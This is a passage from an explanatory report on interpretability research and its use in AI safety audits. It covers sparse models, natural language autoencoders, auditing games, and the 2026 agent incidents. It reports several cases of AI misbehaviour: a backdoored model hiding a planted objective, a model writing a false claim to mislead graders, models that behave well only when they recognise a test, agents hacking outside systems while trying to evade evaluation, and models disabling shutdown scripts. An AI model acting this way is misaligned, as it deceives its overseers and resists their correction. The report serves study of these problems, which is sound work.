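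Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability. But the researchers found it difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

### Cheaper ways to get some of the same benefit

One way to ease this tradeoff is to keep the ordinary model and use a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections at each layer that translate activations between the two. Researchers can then change something they understand in the sparse model and see whether the dense model responds as expected. The results were preliminary, and the accuracy of the translation limits the accuracy of the explanation.

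Another way is to limit activations without limiting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* did this, and an AI model found the resulting neurons easier to describe. But describing single neurons achieves less than tracing a whole circuit, and the neurons may still interact in complicated ways.

Developers would also have less reason to use sparse weights if ordinary neurons are already as readable as Cammarata thinks. But sparse weights still help researchers work out which of a neuron's connections mattered for a given answer. A neuron in an ordinary network may have thousands of connections, and knowing its main function isn't enough to identify the ones that mattered.

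### Who would pay

A company with competitors is very unlikely to sell a weight-sparse model while such models cost anything close to what they do now. Even a 100-fold cost penalty would wipe out several generations of progress. Small sparse models are more likely to be useful for research, or for narrow jobs where a modest model is good enough and someone must be able to check every step.

The monitorability tax is more affordable. Companies already pay to monitor their models. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with outside tools for its customers, at what it calls significant computing cost. A company could accept slower and longer reasoning when a model works on its security systems or helps to train its successor, and use the cheaper setting for most customers. Charging every customer for the longer reasoning would be harder, because a rival that didn't use it could offer the same answers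 at half the price in the example above. Competition discourages safety in the same way in the race model.

Until recently, a good reply to all this was that developers didn't have to give up performance to keep models readable. Models reasoned better when they wrote more, and writing more also made them easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning left monitorability roughly unchanged supports that reply. If models that perform well also reason readably, competition will preserve readable reasoning without any rule or sacrifice.

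*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tested how closely performance and monitorability are related in small open-weight models and found only a weak and variable relationship. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, versions that were better at mathematics also had more readable reasoning about mathematics, but in other subjects better performance often went with less readable reasoning. In a 4-billion-parameter model, better performance went with less readable reasoning in mathematics but more readable reasoning in programming. Training on instructions made the smaller model highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

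So readable reasoning came with better performance in many cases, but only because the model still needed to write. Astra's results suggest that this need is shrinking for easy and moderately difficult tasks. Long and difficult work, which includes most of what people fear an AI could do to escape control, may still require written reasoning for some time. Developers can't assume that the same tasks will always require it, and they would notice a change only if they kept testing each new model without its chain of thought.

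## What interpretability has found in released models and after incidents

The less of its reasoning a model writes down, the more its developer needs methods that read its activations. Those methods justify the extra effort only if they find things that simpler methods miss. Many of the published examples come from Anthropic, starting with a test in which the company deliberately planted a fault.

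### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game. A red team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and several blue teams investigated the model to identify that objective.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the red team planted the objective. The team first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to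 conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to identify the model's motive, which was to exploit known errors in the scoring, and not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in odd places.

Several teams succeeded, as Amodei reported, but how much interpretability tools helped is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data, where a search for "reward model" brings up the invented documents almost immediately. In a later study, Bricken and colleagues gave AI agents an SAE for the same investigation. The agents succeeded when the SAE's training text included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

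A developer auditing its own model has the training data, so searching it is a fair method. But the search works only if some document describes the fault, and a model could also acquire a bad motive from thousands of examples that each look harmless.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations in ordinary text. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study, and each training step works as follows:

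1. The verbalizer receives the activations for one token, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. A program measures the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of explanation that led to a good reconstruction.

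The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)*

If guessing the mean every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An explanation can score well without being true or even in readable English. The two models could develop a code that only they can interpret, and in some early experiments the text did become garbled while the score rose. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from readable text. To check for a code, they shuffled the explanations' bullet points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly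 worse, which suggests that the information did not depend on peculiar wording.

They also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot, the NLA's explanation suggested that the model was already planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of its other answers were incoherent. So the explanation had captured at least part of the plan.

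### Faults found before release

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the user had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggested that the word was not the cause. The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from slight cues. This led the team to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English and paired with untranslated responses.

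This is probably the best example so far of an NLA being useful. The transcripts showed only that the model had switched languages. The NLA gave the researchers a reason to look for a particular fault, which they could confirm without relying on the NLA.

In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool disagreed, which looked dishonest. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at that answer. An attribution graph supported the finding that the answer was precomputed. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the team concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. The distinction is useful because a developer would respond differently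 to a model that overtrusts its own arithmetic than to one that sets out to mislead.

In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task during training without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. According to the NLA, the model was reasoning about whoever would grade the task and saw the line as a way to mislead them. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output. Anyone reading the program could have caught the false statement, but the NLA added an account of the motive, which is the hardest part to check.

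### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Researchers can check for this by suppressing the activations that represent the model's suspicion that it is being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They chose 50 tokens at random from each transcript, had the NLA explain the activations at each, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never stated any suspicion. It stated suspicion in more than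 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, where it could blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

In one blackmail transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The technology site Noqta reports that explanations showed this kind of suspicion in two other evaluations, on about 16% of tasks in which the model could run destructive code and 26% of the prompts in a programming benchmark. In ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share, the rate was below 1%.

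The 5% line is rough. The researchers based it on 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions. The NLA flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate in such sessions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The method also magnifies small errors, because it counts a transcript if any one of 50 explanations mentions a test. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one explanation per thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts even if there were no real awareness in any of them.

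The case rests more on experiments in which the researchers changed the model's internal state or the prompts. Measured awareness rose in all six evaluations they tried when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fell when they weakened it. When Claude rewrote the prompts in 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness but can't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 random tokens out of several thousand and usually missed the relevant passage.

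These results cast doubt on tests that a model passes without saying it suspects it is being tested, but they don't show that Opus 4.6 would have behaved worse if it had thought the situation was real. When Anthropic audited Opus 4.6, it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested in nine alignment evaluations, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use those runs to track that awareness rather than the model's behaviour.

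### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned the 2025 auditing game into a benchmark for AI agents. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model that had the hidden objective, used the tools the researchers allowed, and submitted a report. The agent won if its report established that the model had knowledge of reward models' biases as a documented phenomenon.

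Agents with an NLA could win without seeing any training data, which the researchers say they had not reliably observed with earlier tools. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

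The success rate was still low. Noqta puts it at 12% to 15% with NLAs, compared with under 3% without them. If a developer ran the agent ten times and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 72% to 80% of the time, but attempts that use the same tool probably miss the same things. The developer would also have to recognise the right report among the ten.

Searching the training data remained a strong method where it was possible. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, NLAs gave them no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those that could search only the first stage, because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents discovered.

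An NLA's results also depend on which layer it reads. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the network. Others, trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular biases of the model but not the reward-model idea behind them. An auditor who doesn't know what the fault is can't know in advance which layer will reveal it.

### Where the explanations go wrong

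NLAs can generate false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one produced the name of a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Anyone can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a false statement about what the model was thinking looks just as plausible, and there is usually nothing to check it against.

The team found some signs of which claims to trust. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several nearby tokens. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. The team tested these signs only on claims about the text and has not shown that they work for claims about a model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor needs.

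The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer things that were not in the activations and describe them as if they were. A probe is too simple to do this. There may also be information that no language model can put into words, which an NLA would miss.

The last difficulty is the amount of computation NLAs need. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. Long transcripts are common in their audits, so they have to choose which passages to read. This works when something strange has already happened in a known place, but less well when an agent has run for days and nobody knows where it went wrong.

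### What investigators learned after the 2026 incidents

The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were long-running systems of this kind. So far, nearly everything the public knows about them comes from what they did and wrote.

Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such unreliable analysis would have been a problem even if every transcript had fully recorded the reasons of the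 OpenAI agent under investigation.

The investigation also had consequences inside OpenAI, which fired three safety employees around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had wanted to understand how and why the attack happened and worried about models becoming less legible.

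OpenAI responded to other failures mainly by improving its tests and monitoring. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that, while staff were using a model trained for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access to the model, built new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. These steps don't require knowing what happens inside the network.

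No white-box analysis of the agents that attacked Hugging Face appears to be public. The closest public work is Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), published two months after the attack. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect the signal as the model works. Goodfire describes the attack as an unusually stark example of reward hacking, because the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

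If the same signal was present in OpenAI's agents, a probe might have flagged them before they reached Hugging Face's systems. Someone would have to run the probe on those agents to find out. A probe alone can't establish the claim in the study's title, because a signal that accompanies cheating could reflect a difficult or badly specified task, without the model representing its own behaviour as cheating.

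The research institute Ai2 publishes the data and code for its models' later training. It says Goodfire has also used them to predict how training would change a model, trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test targeted fixes. After a breach, this kind of tracing could help a developer find which examples taught its agents to behave as they did, but outsiders can do it only if they have the developer's training data.

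### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

OpenAI has now agreed to provide that kind of access. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as four organisations whose staff would study its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI may give them versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, depending on the assessment.

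Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. IT之家 reports that their access includes internal signals from the training process, and that they will look for problems ordinary monitoring may miss. This has an advantage over auditing the finished model, because if a bad tendency appears during training, researchers can compare the versions saved before and after and look at the data in between. They might also correct it before the company has spent the rest of its training budget.

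But Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Good debugging doesn't need an independent assessor, but the public gets an independent check only if Goodfire publishes its findings, and it has promised to publish some of them.

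Mother Jones considers Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because nobody has explained what "deep access" means. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen them. These limits probably matter less to Goodfire than to the others, since tracing a fault through a network requires activations and data more than staff conversations or messages, but they matter a lot to anyone checking whether OpenAI acts on what it learns.

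Goodfire also has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. According to IT之家, Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up. The sum is tiny compared with Goodfire's valuation and is unlikely to influence its findings, but it shows that both companies wanted access to the same small pool of expertise.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months testing a related claim, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before writing each token, so the answer may depend on more than the written reasoning.

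### A new leader every seven weeks

Investigations of this length are slow compared with the market. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Apollo's four months is roughly two and a half times as long. By the time Apollo publishes, OpenAI may be selling a model that Apollo has not examined.

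Even tests of behaviour may not be finished before a release. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, finding a jailbreak that got around them all took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version before its release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

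Developers don't always have to build interpretability tools from scratch. Anthropic usually adapts an NLA from an early version of a model and finds that it transfers well to later versions with different training, although the company hasn't studied this carefully. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 graphics chips, a trivial amount of computing for a large developer. Training an NLA for a frontier model would take far more computing, perhaps a prohibitive amount.

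Human investigation is harder to speed up. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's team spent six days on site. If the attorney general is right and each incident took that long to examine, one team would need 480 working days for all of them, and the lead on Epoch's index might change a dozen times in that period.

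### What system cards report, and whether it changes a release

Anthropic says all of its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra relied much more on the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Google DeepMind has published many interpretability tools, but for its Gemma models rather than Gemini.

On this evidence, Anthropic uses interpretability more than other developers do when deciding whether a model is safe, or at least writes about it more. Readers of a system card usually can't tell whether a white-box result settled an argument among the staff or only illustrated a conclusion they had already reached by other means.

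No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of something it saw in a model's activations. When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, reports attributed the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. The closest case is the language-switching fault in Opus 4.6, because correcting data of that kind changes the model that customers receive. But that is a repair, and Anthropic would presumably have released the model either way.

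The lack of a public example is weaker evidence than it seems. Interpretability may be most useful during training, when a team fixes a problem and nobody outside learns of it. Decisions also rarely rest on one kind of evidence. If behavioural tests and activations both suggested that a model was dangerous, the company would probably cite the tests, which are easier to explain. Still, after several years of research and more than a year of use in audits, the strongest claim the public record supports is that interpretability helps explain faults developers have already noticed.

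### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Amodei's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Results on the auditing benchmark are far from that. An agent with the best available tool usually failed to find one planted objective in a small model from 2024, even though it was told to look for a root cause. Skilled people might do better, and tools have improved quickly since 2025. But a real audit is harder in one respect, because the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

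Anthropic reported on its progress in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026. The roadmap had included an alignment goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic says interpretability has become an important part of how it assesses alignment. It had also used models with deliberate faults to test its arguments that Claude is safe, though less extensively than it had intended. A check on a sample of its training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company no longer runs it routinely.

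Anthropic then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. It still promises to keep the public constitution up to date, but it has set no new dated target for alignment or interpretability. In the same update, it added goals on security and policy and kept its existing goals on misuse and internal monitoring.

This could be a sensible decision. Anthropic had done much of what it set out to do, and a target such as including interpretability in every system card is easy to meet without detecting anything. The company also says it tries not to make its goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. But the timing is awkward. Anthropic thinks AI may be able to automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and by then it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently.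 In February 2026 it believed its methods were good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. In September, Hubinger, whose team stress-tests those methods, said auditing was getting really hard.

A replacement goal would be more informative if it measured how well faults are detected. For example, Anthropic could commit to finding a stated share of the faults that a separate team had planted in a current frontier model, without searching the training data and with a limit on false alarms. A low score would be strong evidence that the 2027 goal had not been met, though a high score would not prove that it had.

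## Why interpretability teams moved from full understanding to practical tests

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to understand whole networks. The team now favours research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

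Leading members of both teams had recently endorsed the older aim. In January 2025, Lindsey and DeepMind's Neel Nanda published the survey with Sharkey and colleagues, expressing the hope that understanding a network's mechanisms would give greater assurance about its behaviour. Amodei expressed a similar hope three months later with his "MRI for AI". Neither team's main goal is now to keep pace in the sense of explaining a growing share of each new model. But the change could help interpretability catch up in another sense, by answering the questions developers most need answered.

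### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain why they no longer aim to reverse-engineer models completely. They want above all for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well. They had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, both their own and other people's. To the objection that they are just giving up, they reply "Maybe?" and concede that in a strictly technical sense they are.

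One of several obstacles they list is that SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error isn't just noise.

Another obstacle is self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate. Suppose a part adds 5 points to the score of the correct answer, and later parts add 4 extra points when it is switched off. The score would fall by only 1 point, and the researchers would think the part was unimportant.

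Newer models also do more that needs explaining. Before an agent does anything harmful, it may write thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random, and use outside tools. A perfect account of how it produced one token would cover very little of that process.

Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded mostly with the clear structure, and they are willing to leave much of the rest unexplained. That is reasonable when looking for the main cause of a common fault, but riskier when the fault is rare, because it could depend on those messy rules.

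Interpretability teams also changed course because they could now directly study problems that researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory. By 2025, models were recognising when they were being tested, cheating on tasks and showing other worrying behaviour.

### Measuring progress with proxy tasks

The DeepMind team starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that matters for AGI but that researchers usually can't test yet. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. The team then chooses a proxy task it can measure on a current model, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

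The team's work on SAEs shows why it wanted such tasks. For much of 2024 it tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but nobody knew how accurate a useful reconstruction had to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little from the first half of that year. The team learned far more once it asked what SAEs could do that simpler methods couldn't.

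A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes that it should lie would do very well on a test made up of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep looking for ways a task differs from the real goal, and to replace the task if it stops being informative.

Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one project that members of the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to correct itself. The base model could continue reasonably well after "Wait", which suggested that it could backtrack but couldn't tell when to. The researchers then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote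 the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This confirmed a prediction the researchers had drawn from their explanation, which is much better evidence for it than its plausibility alone.

### Starting with the simplest method

Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

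They followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model had to solve a series of maths problems, and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team stopped investigating without examining the model's activations.

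The explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The method also depends on the chain of thought containing the real reason, which is less likely for GPT-6 Astra than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This approach stretches the meaning of interpretability. The team's work now includes any attempt to understand a model's behaviour, with or without looking inside the model, and any use of a model's activations, even if nobody learns how the model works. A company could therefore do more "interpretability" work without learning more about its models' internal computation.

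### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Nanda and colleagues' first example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them.

Lindsey's team recorded the model's activations on a pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, *v*, which the researchers subtracted while the model worked:

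*v = a(test) − a(real user)*

*a′ = a − kv*

Here *a* is the model's normal activations, *a′* is the altered version, and *k* sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved in about 8% of cases when the direction was subtracted. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of work on them. Nanda said in his talk that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here.

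The 8% figure may be misleading. If *v* also contains something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could cause bad behaviour that the model would never have shown in real use. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened, but say it is important to check. Lindsey's team found that many directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail. Researchers who kept trying directions until the model misbehaved could create the result they were looking for.

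The example partly supports both sides. A crude method repaired a broken test, which no complete map of a network has done. But researchers can't know what the repaired test measured without some understanding of what the direction represents.

### What Anthropic changed a year later

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what Anthropic's safety staff now need. The first is monitorability. He says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and he cites similar findings from OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that developers urgently need to improve and use monitors that read activations.

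His second reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved. Claude and others have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation influenced the decision. His team has worked hard to find the causes and explain them to the public.

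The third is generalisation, or how training on one set of examples changes a model's behaviour in other situations. Anthropic wants to anticipate these changes before a new model misbehaves. A project supervised by DeepMind researchers shows what this work could involve. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and the team wanted to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing the activations for unwanted concepts during training. The same method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

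Anthropic still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. It now studies models at several levels of detail instead of always breaking them into their smallest parts. One of its newer methods is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these grids over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably.

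The team has also kept tools from its older programme. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates*, more than a year after DeepMind had made SAE research a lower priority.

Anthropic's approach to practical work is looser than DeepMind's. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey prefers to follow his curiosity and use objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two studying what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is inside the model. They found a direction that seemed to represent it, and could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team tries to judge within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and might have dropped this one. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team can reasonably wait longer because it has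 good judgement and early access to new models, which offer many easy discoveries.

### Why interpretability can't give high assurance alone

Nanda had lowered his expectations well before his team's announcement. Wiblin introduced a September 2025 podcast interview with him by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda was milder. He said, as quoted in a discussion of the interview, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want.

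He had made a more specific argument in a post called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that interpretability may be able to show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little".

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit would find it 15% of the time if it existed, about the best rate on Anthropic's auditing benchmark. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a positive result proves that the model has a hidden objective, but a negative result only lowers the chance from 10% to 8.6%. An audit that found 90% of hidden objectives would lower it to 1.1%, but developers would first have to show that the audit finds objectives nobody planted at the same rate.

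Nanda thinks no current line of research, including interpretability, will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He still supports interpretability research because helping with earlier systems would be enough to justify it. He sees it as one layer of protection among several.

An extra layer helps most if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of sabotage attempts and a probe misses 50%. If their failures are independent, only 10% of attempts get past both. If the probe catches only attempts that the monitor would also have caught, 20% still do. This is a good reason to keep even a mediocre white-box method, as long as it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

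Other critics think the field should never have pursued full understanding so heavily. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, evidently the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. The commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. Hendrycks later wrote *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* with Laura Hiscott.

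Full understanding is difficult partly because an explanation has to compress so much. A 100,000-word book explaining a model with a trillion weights would have to cover 10 million weights per word. A much longer explanation could include more, but no one could read and check it all. Olah himself has said that much of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

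A compressed description can still be useful. Engineers can predict how a steam engine will behave from temperature and pressure, without following each molecule. Anthropic's work on higher levels of description could succeed in a similar way. But temperature is an average, and a description of a model that averages over its behavior may hide the rare circumstances in which it becomes dangerous.

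### The case for keeping the older aim

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's weight-sparse networks are some of the best evidence for that aim, since researchers understood one circuit well enough to predict when it would fail.

The main argument for ambitious research is that practical tools may stop working on the models where developers need them most. A probe tested on today's models may rely on a pattern that a more capable model lacks. Researchers may not notice this unless they know why the probe worked and can check whether that reason still applies.

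Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind say that detecting deception in models that reason in activations instead of text would be extremely important. But they find such models hard to study productively without knowing what they will look like, and they think it is usually best to wait until good proxy tasks exist. With new models appearing every few weeks, researchers who wait may have little time to prepare once the right model exists. Starting earlier may not help, though, because basic research may not carry over to the new model. Nanda and colleagues say that much past work in mechanistic interpretability hasn't carried over, though they suggest that some subjects, such as superposition, have stayed relevant across several model designs.

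Another argument is that short-term measures can lead research in the wrong direction. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, points out that interpretability methods require the extra work of looking inside a model but have to compete with black-box methods that don't. Researchers then keep the methods that score well, whether or not they improve understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that a measure can mislead, but they would judge even ambitious research by its results on tasks. Otherwise, researchers could spend years improving a reconstruction score that never becomes useful, as Nanda and colleagues believe they did for part of 2024.

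A commenter on DeepMind's post named Richard argued more broadly that asking scientists to explain in advance how their work will have an effect steers them away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin, he noted, could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and a third said that open-ended curiosity also drove AI to its present capability.

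Richard answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking. In his view, the field put that aside when it began to scale up neural networks and pursue benchmark scores, which were easier to measure than understanding. If he is right, chasing benchmarks helped capability get so far ahead of understanding, and interpretability researchers should be careful about doing the same. But benchmarks also helped capability researchers discard ideas that didn't work, and DeepMind's team wants proxy tasks to do that for interpretability.

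The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to keep working on ambitious ideas, and they admit that curiosity-driven science may produce the most important breakthroughs. Members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. They also find it hard to tell how many people still pursue full reverse-engineering, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the field has too many or too few.

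### Disappointment, deadlines or the next release

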